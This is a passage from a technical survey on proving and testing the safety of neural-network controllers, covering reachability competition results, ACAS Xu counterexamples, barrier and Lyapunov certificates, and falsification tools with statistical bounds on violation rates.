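| TORA, a cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 20 for two of three controllers | 10 or 20 | Proved for all three |
| Unicycle, a simple car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Proved |
| VerticalCAS, aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | Nine networks of 5 × 20 | 10 | Three cases proved, five violated |
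| Single pendulum | 2 | | 20 | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | | 20 | Proved for one controller, violated by the other |
| Airplane | 12 | | 20 | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Unknown |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | Proved for both controllers |
| CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart | 4 | | 500 | Proved only for a smaller initial set |

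Several benchmarks have more than one instance, such as different controllers or starting conditions. The tools' own tables contain these verdicts:

| Tool | Main methods | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds for the network, Taylor models for the plant | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the plant | 11 | 4 | 2 |
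| immrax | Intervals and polytopes with linear bounds | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The totals can't be used to rank the tools, because the tools did not all attempt the same instances. The tools also didn't always check the same system. The version of immrax in the competition models the controller as reacting continuously, while in the benchmarks the controller acts only at fixed intervals. For the single pendulum, immrax found a violation and the other three tools proved safety. Both verdicts can be right, because they apply to different systems. For attitude control, the report's table marks immrax's result as a violation, but its text describes the result as a proof.

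The VerticalCAS proofs cover less than the benchmark requires. The specification allows the pilot to respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations, and the choice can change at every step. The tools instead fixed one rule for the whole run, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

Spacecraft docking remained unsolved. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the report says its reachable set "explodes over time", and CORA could not prove that the spacecraft stayed within the speed limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Some initial states are also close to the limit. At the fastest and closest corner of the initial set, the speed is about 0.396 and the limit about 0.403.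 JuliaReach also failed on the full initial set, but succeeded when the range of initial velocities was half as wide.

CORA's CartPole proof also applies to a reduced initial set, with each range cut to 40% of its width. With four variables, this leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the enclosures looser.

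The quadrotor shows how much the choice of method can matter. CORA proved the specification in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only with each of the six initial ranges made a hundred times narrower, which reduced the initial set to 10⁻¹² of its original volume.

The 2026 results hardly differ from those of 2025. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks with these four tools and a fifth, NNV. For the single pendulum, NNV needed 1,400 pieces and 99 seconds, JuliaReach needed 12 pieces and 11 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took less than a second. The main change in 2026 was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for its double-pendulum proof falling from 40 minutes to 14.

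### The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions. If an enclosure contains states in which the controller chooses different actions, the tool has to follow each action, and a small error can become a large one. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, give this as a reason such controllers are particularly hard to verify.

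The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the aircraft system whose networks Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. It advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the original design stores its decisions in more than 2 GB of tables, too much for older aircraft computers. A prototype replaced the tables with 45 networks that need about 3 MB. Every second, one network chooses one of five advisories: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right or "clear of conflict". The choice of network depends on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

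Much of the research on these networks checked single decisions, such as whether the system commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Checking a single decision doesn't show whether the turn is early enough, or what the system will advise a few seconds later. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore checked the closed loop over the full range of speeds. It assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

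Bak and Tran's method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so verifying the network only requires running it at the grid points. They divided the near-collision states, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other, into 1,267,200 sets. For each set, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the positions in which the networks give the required advisory. They repeated this until no positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. A path that reaches this distance is a counterexample for the rounded system. They then ran the original networks from the start of that path and refined the grid if no near-collision followed.

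The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the first ones it found also led to collisions with the original networks. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

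The analysis proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to the rounded system, not to the original networks. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the analysis found a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

Simulation would probably have missed that collision. When the two aircraft were also changing their relative altitude, as in this case, random simulation found only about seven collisions in 150 million runs. The aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those collisions.

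## How can compliance be proved for all time?

A proof that a controller is safe for 20 steps leaves step 21 open. Proofs for every horizon use induction, which examines only one step of the closed loop but does so for every state in a chosen set S. The set must meet three conditions:

- S contains all initial states.
- S contains no unsafe states.
- From every state in S, the next state is also in S.

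Every run then starts in S, never leaves it and so never becomes unsafe. Such a set is an inductive invariant.

For the first specification of the running example, "always |x| at most 1.25", the interval from −1.25 to 1.25 is such a set. It contains every starting state, since these lie between 0 and 1, and it contains no unsafe state. If x lies between −1 and 1, the next state is 1.2x, whose magnitude is at most 1.2. If x lies between 1 and 1.25, the next state is 0.2x + 1, which lies between 1.2 and 1.25. By symmetry, x between −1.25 and −1 also stays in the interval. This proves the specification for every horizon, whereas interval arithmetic couldn't prove it even for two steps.

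Many true properties are not inductive. For example, x never falls below −0.1 from the same starting states, but the state −0.09 satisfies this property and its successor, −0.108, does not. The induction step has to cover −0.09 even though no run from a permitted start reaches it. The proof therefore needs a stronger property, such as the invariant that x stays between 0 and 1.25, which excludes everything below −0.1. Finding a suitable stronger property is usually the hard part of the proof.

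### k-induction

Another remedy is to assume more about the past. In k-induction, the verifier proves that

- the first k states of every run satisfy the property;
- any k consecutive states that satisfy the property lead to another state that satisfies it.

Suppose we already know that |x| never exceeds 2, and we want to prove that x never lies between 1.3 and 1.4. Ordinary induction fails because 1.5 satisfies the property but leads to 1.3, which violates it. k-induction with k = 2 succeeds because only states between 1.5 and 2 lead into the forbidden range, and their predecessors would have to be at least 2.5, which the known bound rules out. The first two states of any run that starts between 0 and 1 are at most 1.2, so they also satisfy the property.

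A larger k doesn't always help. For the property "x never falls below −0.1", a run that starts just below zero can satisfy the property for any number of steps before violating it, so k-induction fails for every k.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues applied k-induction to a neural controller that steers one spacecraft towards another. The state has two position coordinates and two velocities. The distance to the target doesn't fall at every step, so they proved that, after some number of steps k, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount. Speed can't fall forever, so the distance must eventually fall. Distance and speed are both measured as sums of absolute values, which keeps the property piecewise linear.

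They divided the states into 71 regions, covering positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis. The network verifier Marabou proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Half of the regions took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. For an earlier controller with two layers of 256, the proof had failed in many regions at every k they tried, because that controller sometimes flew steadily away from the target before turning round.

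The proved property doesn't yet guarantee that the spacecraft will dock. Mandal and colleagues leave open whether the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it starts to approach. Their argument also applies the property repeatedly along a run, but they checked it only over a bounded range of states, so the proof doesn't cover runs that leave this range.

### Barrier certificates

When there are several state variables, it is convenient to describe the set S by a function. A barrier certificate is a function h that is at least zero on S and negative outside it. Writing g for the closed-loop map, as before, the three conditions become

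- h(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state x;
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x;
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0.

In the running example, h(x) = 1.25 − |x| works. It is a ReLU network itself, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Many plants change continuously, so there is no next state. Their rule ẋ = f(x) gives the state's rate of change, with the policy's action already included in f. The rate at which h changes along a run is then ∇h(x)·f(x), where ∇h is the gradient of h. For a smooth h whose gradient isn't zero on the boundary of S, the last condition becomes

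∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0,

so no run at the boundary is heading outwards. Tools often check the stronger condition ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x) on all of S, for some positive α. This lets h fall while the state is well inside S, but less and less quickly as the state nears the boundary.

### Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate leaves open whether the system ever settles. To prove that it settles at a state x*, control engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that the closed loop keeps losing. On an invariant set S, it must satisfy

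- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in S;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, with a constant κ between 0 and 1.

Every run that starts in S then converges to x*. In the running example, let V(x) = |x − 1.25| and let S be the interval from 0.5 to 2. Each step reduces V to a fifth of its value above 1, and by at least 13% between 0.5 and 1, so every run that starts in S converges to 1.25.

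Network verifiers usually check conditions on boxes, while S can have a curved boundary. Li and colleagues therefore define S as the part of a box B where V is below a threshold ρ, and check that every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

Requiring V to fall everywhere in the box would often reject a valid certificate. In the example, let B be the interval from −2 to 2. The step from −0.5 to −0.6 raises V from 1.75 to 1.85, so V fails this condition. Setting ρ = 0.75 excludes the step from the check because V(−0.5) is above the threshold.

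### Certificates for reaching a goal

When computer scientists prove that a program terminates, they call the quantity that makes progress at every step a ranking function. A similar function can prove that a controller reaches a goal and avoids the unsafe states on the way. It needs constants α > β and ε > 0 such that

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state;
- V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

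If V also has a lower bound, every run from an initial state must reach the goal.

Suppose the running example starts between 0.5 and 1, the goal is to exceed 1.2, and states below 0.4 are unsafe. The function V(x) = |x − 1.25| works again, with β = 0.75, α = 0.85 and ε = 0.04. V must fall from at most 0.75 to below 0.05, so the proof guarantees arrival within 18 steps, although the run from 0.5 needs only five.

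The fixed amount ε is essential. If the goal were to exceed 1.25, V would still fall at every step, but by less and less, and no run would ever reach the goal.

### Supermartingales for random plants

If the plant is random, V may rise on an unlucky step, so the conditions apply to its average. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. Let E[V(x′) | x] be the average of V over the possible next states from x. To bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, V must satisfy

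- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state;
- V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state;
- E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x) for every safe state.

The probability of ever becoming unsafe from x₀ is then at most V(x₀). Suppose each step halves the state with probability 2/3 and doubles it with probability 1/3, and states of 8 or more are unsafe. The average next state equals the current one, so V(x) = x/8 meets all three conditions. The probability of ever reaching 8 from 1 is therefore at most 1/8, and in this example the bound is exact.

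We can prove that a random system reaches a goal by finding a non-negative function V that satisfies E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε outside the goal, for some constant ε > 0. The system then reaches the goal from x₀ with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) lists rules of this kind for many types of specification, including returning to a region infinitely often. For some of these rules, researchers have also proved the converse, that a certificate exists whenever the property holds. Abate describes such converse results as newer and less explored.

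### The learner-verifier loop

Engineers used to design certificates by hand, often from the physics of the plant. Abate's research programme trains neural networks as certificates instead. A "neural proof" combines a rule, such as the Lyapunov conditions, with a network that satisfies it. Training alone gives no guarantee, so a learner and a verifier take turns:

1. The learner trains a candidate to satisfy the conditions on a sample of states.
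2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If there is no such state, the candidate is a certificate. Otherwise the learner adds the state to its sample and trains again.

Suppose the running example must keep |x| at most 1.3, and the learner looks for a barrier of the form h(x) = c − |x|. From the samples 0, 0.5 and 0.9, it might propose c = 1.1. The verifier returns x = 1, whose successor 1.2 lies outside the proposed set. The learner tries c = 1.22, and the verifier returns x = 1.22, whose successor is 1.244. The learner then tries c = 1.26, which has no counterexample. But a learner that raised c only as far as each counterexample required would try 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and so on forever, without reaching 1.25, the smallest value that works.

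The states that the verifier returned show that the candidate sets fail, but not that the policy is unsafe. Runs from 1 and 1.22 leave those sets but never exceed 1.25, so they satisfy the specification. A counterexample may also be a state that no run reaches, such as the earlier −0.09. Refuting the policy requires a run from an initial state to an unsafe one, and for the bound of 1.22, the run 1, 1.2, 1.24 is an example. No certificate exists for that bound, so a learner-verifier loop would keep rejecting candidates, whereas simulating two steps shows that the policy violates the bound.

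### Checking neural barriers

ReLU barriers raise a difficulty on continuous-time plants because they have no gradient where two linear pieces meet. Some earlier methods simply assigned a derivative to ReLU at its kink, which isn't rigorous. Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. On each linear piece, h(x) = w·x + b for some vector w and number b. S is invariant exactly when, on every piece that contains a full-sized part of the boundary,

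w·f(x) ≥ 0 at all boundary points in that piece.

For a diamond-shaped set, this means checking its four sides, including their endpoints, so the corners need no separate check. An earlier exact method also required checking every combination of pieces that meet at a point, which is 1,023 combinations if ten pieces meet.

The algorithm finds the relevant pieces by starting with one point inside S and one outside, then repeatedly halving the segment between them until it locates the boundary. It then follows the boundary from piece to piece. On each piece, an optimiser looks for a boundary point with w·f(x) < 0. If it finds none and the plant is nonlinear, the solver dReal tries to prove that none exists. dReal works with a numerical tolerance, so its result can be inconclusive.

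Ren and colleagues tested 24 barriers with 16 to 192 hidden neurons, on systems with two to six state variables. The algorithm proved 17 correct and refuted seven. The earlier method proved five, returned "unknown" for 13 and crashed on six. The systems whose barriers were refuted may still be safe, since another barrier might work.

Checking time grew steeply with the number of neurons and state variables. For the system with four state variables, a barrier with 48 neurons took about 1,000 times as long to check as one with 16. A barrier with 20 neurons for a system with six state variables took about 5,000 times as long as a barrier with 32 neurons for a system with two.

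*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies control barrier functions that use tanh. These require only that some permitted action keeps the state in S. They prove that a safe action is always available, but a given policy is safe only if it chooses such actions.

LightCROWN divides the state space into a grid and checks the cells that appear to contain the boundary. It bounds the derivative of tanh exactly, whereas the CROWN baseline uses looser linear bounds. The table gives results for networks trained to withstand small changes in the state, with α = 0.

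| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | LightCROWN: cells proved | CROWN: cells proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 99.3% in 27 s | 99.2% in 28 s |
| Dubins car, a simple vehicle model | 3 | 64 | 90.5% in 80 s | 75.6% in 96 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 | 92.8% in 903 s | 37.5% in 1,503 s |

A proof of invariance requires verifying every boundary cell, so verifying 99.3% of them is not enough. The tool returns "UNSAFE" when it can't verify a cell, but the cause may be loose bounds rather than a real violation.

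LightCROWN can also miss parts of the boundary because it keeps a cell only if h has different signs at some of its corners. This test assumes that h changes fairly steadily within each cell. For h(x) = 1.25 − |x|, a cell from −2 to 2 has negative values at both ends, so LightCROWN would discard it even though it contains the whole boundary. A finer grid reduces this risk but quickly becomes impractical. The quadrotor grid has six intervals per variable, or 46,656 cells. With the 50 intervals per variable used for the car, it would have more than 15 billion cells.

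### Composing certificates

Another way to cover a large region is to verify it in stages. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) returns to the docking task. Its specification includes a distance-dependent speed limit, like the one the competition tools failed to prove for spacecraft docking. Simulated controllers needed at least 50 steps on average to dock, too many for unrolling.

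One study trained controllers and reach-while-avoid certificates together in a learner-verifier loop, with Marabou as the verifier. The controllers had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the certificates had two of 30. For starting positions up to 1 metre from the target along each axis, the standard method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts with a limit of 12 hours. Fixing the certificate's value in the goal and in the unsafe set, instead of having the network learn it, extended the range to 3 metres.

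Chaining certificates together can extend the guarantee to larger regions. In spacecraft docking, the first controller docks the spacecraft from nearby. The second only has to bring it to a state where the first certificate's value is at most β, because the first certificate guarantees docking from there. Further stages work the same way, and a simple rule switches between controllers.

| Starting positions, along each axis | Certificates in the chain | Total time | Successful attempts at the last stage |
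|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 m | 1 | 1.0 h | 2 of 5 |
| Up to 5 m | 2 | 1.8 h | 5 of 5 |
| Up to 7 m | 3 | 2.5 h | 5 of 5 |
| Up to 9 m | 4 | 3.6 h | 5 of 5 |
| Up to 11 m | 5 | 5.7 h | 5 of 5 |

The times count only the fastest of the five attempts at each stage.

These certificates prove that the spacecraft eventually docks, but they give no useful deadline. A certificate's value was guaranteed to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, so a fall from 1 to −10 could take up to 110 million steps.

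### When no certificate turns up

A failed search for a certificate is inconclusive, because the system may violate its specification or the search may have covered the wrong kind of function. In the running example, no barrier of the form c − |x| can prove that x never falls below −0.1. The set it certifies would have to contain the starting point 1 and, by symmetry, −1, which is unsafe. The interval from 0 to 1.25 proves the property, but a barrier of this form can't represent it because the interval isn't symmetric about 0.

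The same problem arises with more flexible functions. Korda searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions and notes that some stable continuous-time polynomial systems have none, whatever the degree. But Korda proved that a polynomial discrete-time plant with a ReLU controller has a polynomial Lyapunov function on a bounded region, provided that a sufficiently smooth Lyapunov function with quadratic bounds exists. Because stability is undecidable, there is in general no computable limit on the degree required.

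To find a certificate, Korda's method requires certain polynomials to be sums of squares, which can't be negative. This makes the search a convex optimisation problem. The method found a certificate for every randomly generated stable system it was tested on. With 10 state variables, the solver took 1.2 seconds for a network with 100 neurons and 59 seconds for one with 500. With 50 state variables, it took 46 seconds for a network with 10 neurons, but for one with 100, preparing the problem alone took more than two hours.

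Abate also says that methods urgently need to scale better. One response is to replace the verifier in the loop with a statistical test on sampled runs. This avoids the computationally intensive search over all states and doesn't need a model of the plant, but the guarantee holds only with high probability.

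## How do searches for violations work, and what does a failed search show?

Falsification needs only a way to run the closed loop. A tool picks an initial state and a sequence of inputs or disturbances, simulates the system and checks the resulting trajectory against the specification. The tool can therefore test policies and plants that are too large for a proof or whose internals nobody can inspect.

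Most tools treat the search as an optimisation problem. They score each run by its robustness in signal temporal logic, look for the run with the lowest score, and stop when a score falls below zero, which shows a violation.

### Scoring a run

A few rules determine the score of any formula:

- "The quantity is at most c" scores c minus the quantity.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
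- "Always" takes the smallest score over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

In the running example, the run from 0.5 climbs to 1.20736 in five steps. Suppose the formula requires that |x| always stay at or below 1.22 and that x eventually reach at least 1.1. The first part scores 1.22 − 1.20736 = 0.01264, and the second scores 1.20736 − 1.1 = 0.10736. The run's score is the smaller of the two, so the run satisfies the formula by a margin of only 0.01264.

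For the first part alone, over five steps, starts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have scores of about 0.971, 0.474, 0.225, 0.013 and −0.021. Because the scores fall as the start increases, a search moves towards larger starts.

The score can also hide progress toward a violation. One benchmark requirement for a car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first four. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the score is the larger of two numbers: how far the engine's peak exceeds 3,000 and how far the car's peak speed is below 35. If the engine peaks at 3,500 and the car at 40, these numbers are 500 and −5, and the score is 500. Raising the car's peak speed to 60 lowers the second number to −25 but leaves the score at 500. Requirements on the selected gear are difficult for a different reason. Gears are whole numbers, so the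 score is constant over large regions of the search space.

### Ways to search

Random sampling draws every input independently and ignores the scores. In the five-step example, every start above about 0.5305 leads to a violation, so 47% of random starts between 0 and 1 produce one.

Gradient search follows the slope of the score downward. From a starting value of 0.5, a small increase in that value lowers the score by 0.415 times the increase. Extending this slope predicts a violation once the starting value has risen by 0.0305, which is correct here. But many simulators can't compute slopes, and where the score is flat, the slope doesn't show which way to search.

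Simulated annealing needs only the scores. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard version. At each step, it changes the current input slightly. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and accepts one that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. A change that raises the score by 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 0.1, but less than 1% at T = 0.02. Early in the search, when T is high, it can therefore leave a region where every small change makes the score worse.

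*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes several other approaches among the eight tools in the competition's falsification category. ForeSee uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples a set of candidates and then shifts its sampling towards the best ones. It scores selected parts of the formula numerically and treats the rest as true or false, so that one quantity doesn't hide another.

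ARIsTEO and FlexiFal use surrogate models, which approximate the simulator but take less compute to run. They search the surrogate for a violation and check it in the real simulator. If the simulator doesn't reproduce the violation, they use the result to improve the surrogate. In CRLFal, a second learned agent chooses the system's inputs at each step of the run. Its reward at each step reflects how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation.

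GLLMPro uses GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, to propose inputs. It gives the model the formula, the signal names and the scores of earlier runs.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested how much meaningful names help a language model find violations. In their example, a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle for only the first part of the run gives a peak speed of 119.6 in those 20 seconds and a score of 0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2, which violates the requirement, and a score of −0.21. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, a small language model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "speed", the model needed 1.4 simulations on average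 and never failed.

### The 2026 competition

Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers replayed the reported inputs where their software allowed it. The benchmarks included cars, an engine, a pacemaker and an F-16 that must not hit the ground. Neural networks controlled two of the systems, a levitating magnet and a steam condenser. The contest had two versions, one in which the tools could choose the shape of the input signals and one in which the format was fixed.

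The table shows results for the fixed format. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those attempts. The requirements are:

- Speed: the car stays below 120 for 20 seconds.
- Speed at low revs: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below 50 for the first eight.
- Car chase: a nested condition on the distances between five cars.
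- Magnet: after each change of target, the magnet settles near the new position.

| Tool | Speed | Speed at low revs | Car chase | Magnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (472) | 10 (37) | 10 (277) |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 4 (982) | 10 (33) | 10 (129) |
| ATheNA | 0 | 9 (294) | 10 (92) | 10 (53) |
| CRLFal | 10 (31) | 10 (53) | 10 (4.5) | No result |
| FlexiFal | No result | 10 (265) | 10 (450) | No result |
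| ForeSee | 8 (473) | 10 (252) | 10 (52) | 10 (127) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 9 (317) | 7 (251) | 10 (158) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 (1,132) | 6 (782) | 10 (32) | 10 (76) |

FalCAuN, the eighth tool, doesn't support the fixed format. Khandait and colleagues name no winner, and the numbers of simulations aren't fully comparable. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a separate search goal for each requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo used one budget of 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements, while CRLFal used at most 100 per attempt. The means also leave out failed attempts, which makes tools that often fail look better than they are.

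In the car chase, random sampling did better than some of the sophisticated tools. It needed 37 simulations on average and always succeeded, while GLLMPro needed 251 and failed three times. For the speed limit, the language model's first proposed input was a violation in every run, but random sampling never found one. ATheNA failed too, although its search goal rewarded high throttle and low braking. Full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so an input close to full throttle may still comply.

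### Replacing the policy with a simpler program

A neural controller can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as a simple linear one. Shi and colleagues therefore built Synthify, which first constructs a proxy, a program of one or a few linear controllers that imitates the neural policy, and then searches for violations with the proxy controlling the system. If a violation found with the proxy doesn't occur with the real policy, Synthify uses it to improve the proxy.

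Synthify also handles specifications that combine several requirements. An ordinary search may keep finding violations of whichever requirement is easiest to break, so Synthify chooses which one to target, usually at random and otherwise based on past results.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with Ψ-TaLiRo on eight systems, using simulated annealing in both tools. Each tool made 50 attempts per system, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Synthify found a violation in every attempt, while Ψ-TaLiRo found one in 54.5% of attempts on average. Ψ-TaLiRo never found a violation on three of the systems: a pendulum, a lane-keeping car and a line of eight cars. On the other five, 50 attempts took an average of 97 seconds with Synthify, including the time to build the proxy, and 543 seconds with Ψ-TaLiRo. Synthify's violations covered 83.9% of the individual requirements, compared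 with 35.3% for Ψ-TaLiRo.

Besides saving time, the proxy raised Synthify's success rate, which fell to 51.7% without it. But the study left out seven of the 15 available systems because earlier experiments had found no violations in them. The perfect success rate therefore applies to systems already known to fail, and is little evidence of how Synthify would perform on policies whose violations are very rare.

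### When every search fails

The steam condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. Its recurrent neural controller can violate this requirement, but no tool found a violation in 2026. Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, reports that FReaK, a tool that did not take part in 2026, found violations in all ten attempts, using 45.1 simulations on average, when tools could choose the shape of the inputs. FReaK fits a linear surrogate to the system, computes the surrogate's reachable states and uses a mixed-integer solver to select the run with the lowest score.

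A failed search can support a numerical conclusion if its runs are independent random draws. Suppose that each run violates the specification with probability p. The probability that n runs all comply is

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

If the violation rate p is 3/n or more, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent runs is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. So if n runs show no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 3/n. The 95% describes the method, which would pass a policy with a higher rate at most 5% of the time.

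In 15,000 simulations with randomly sampled inputs, the car never violated its speed limit, so the violation rate among such inputs is below 0.02% with 95% confidence. GLLMPro found violations ten times, so the rate isn't zero.

We need about three million runs without a violation to bound the violation rate at one in a million, which would take 35 days on one machine at one second per run. Finding a violation that occurs at rate p takes 1/p random runs on average, or a million runs for a one-in-a-million violation. A directed search may find it much sooner, which is one reason to compare how much compute search and proof need.

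### Tests that can stop early

Statistical model checking estimates or bounds the probability of a violation from simulated runs. Even a good policy can fail a test that requires a fixed number of runs with no violations. If the true violation rate is 0.5 per million runs, three million runs will all be clean only 22% of the time. If the rate is 0.1 per million, they will all be clean 74% of the time.

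Repeating the test until a policy passes undermines the guarantee. Suppose a developer trains policies that all have a violation rate of 3/n and tests each with n new runs. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so after 14 attempts the chance that at least one has passed is about 51%.

A sequential test is designed for checking results repeatedly as they come in. In the version that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable violation rate, then compares how well each rate fits the results after every run. With rates of 0.1% and 1% and a 5% chance of error in either direction, the test accepts the policy after 326 runs without a violation. Each violation adds about 254 clean runs to the number needed for acceptance, and two violations in the first 185 runs are enough to reject the policy. The test usually finishes quickly in clear cases and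 takes longest when the true violation rate lies between the two chosen rates.

### Sampling rare events

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often, then corrects the probability estimate for this. In the running example, suppose starting states are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the state must stay at or below 1.2399 for two steps. Only starting states above about 0.99958 lead to a violation, so random sampling finds one about once every 2,400 runs.

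If we draw starts only from 0.99 to 1, about one run in 24 violates the bound. This range contains 1% of all starts, so the estimated rate is 1/24 × 0.01 = 1/2,400, which is correct. But the method would miss any violation from a start below 0.99. The new distribution must cover every way the system can fail, and a tester may not know them all.

Splitting divides a rare event into more common stages, such as a robustness score falling below a series of levels. The tester saves the runs that reach each level and restarts copies from there, so the system must still have some randomness after the restart. If runs have a one-in-ten chance of reaching each successive level, six levels correspond to a probability of one in a million. With a thousand runs per level, the tester can estimate that probability from 6,000 runs.

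The 3/n formula doesn't apply to runs from an ordinary directed search. The search chooses each input based on earlier scores, so the runs are neither independent nor typical of operation. In the extreme case, 1,500 simulations of the same input in a deterministic system provide no more evidence than one simulation.

Some tools are designed to account for how a search chose its runs. Part-X, an algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, divides up the input space, fits statistical models to the scores and calculates a 95% upper bound on the share of inputs that violate the requirement. For the F-16, Part-X found no violation and reported an upper bound of 0.00, but another algorithm in the same toolbox found violations in all ten attempts, after 123 simulations on average. For one car-chase requirement, Part-X found violations in nine of ten attempts and still reported 0.00. The bound depends on the fitted models,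 which were evidently wrong here.

### Policies that nobody can inspect

The 3/n bound doesn't depend on how a policy works, so it applies even to policies that testers can only observe. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) designed *ROVER* to help regulators assess such policies. It scores recorded runs against temporal-logic rules and reports the average score, the worst score and the average score among violations. It then recommends which behaviour needs more training.

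In one experiment, a policy drove a car in the video game Mario Kart. One rule required it to return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving. The policy satisfied this rule in 8 of 100 runs before retraining and in 99 afterwards. The worst violation was as severe after retraining as before, with a score of −19 both times.

Sakano and colleagues give no statistical bound and say that ROVER doesn't address coverage or rare events. If the runs are independent, one violation in 100 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 4.7% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the tested track, goal and surroundings, which were the same in every run. The runs differed only because the policy chose its actions partly at random.

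### Policies with memory

Marzari and Marchesini developed RNN-ProVe to estimate how often a recurrent policy's hidden state leads it to a bad action. In Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the method has three stages:

1. During training, record which hidden states occur in each situation.
2. Train a classifier to recognise hidden states that could really occur in a given situation.
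3. Draw hidden states at random, keep those that the classifier accepts, and measure how many lead to a bad action.

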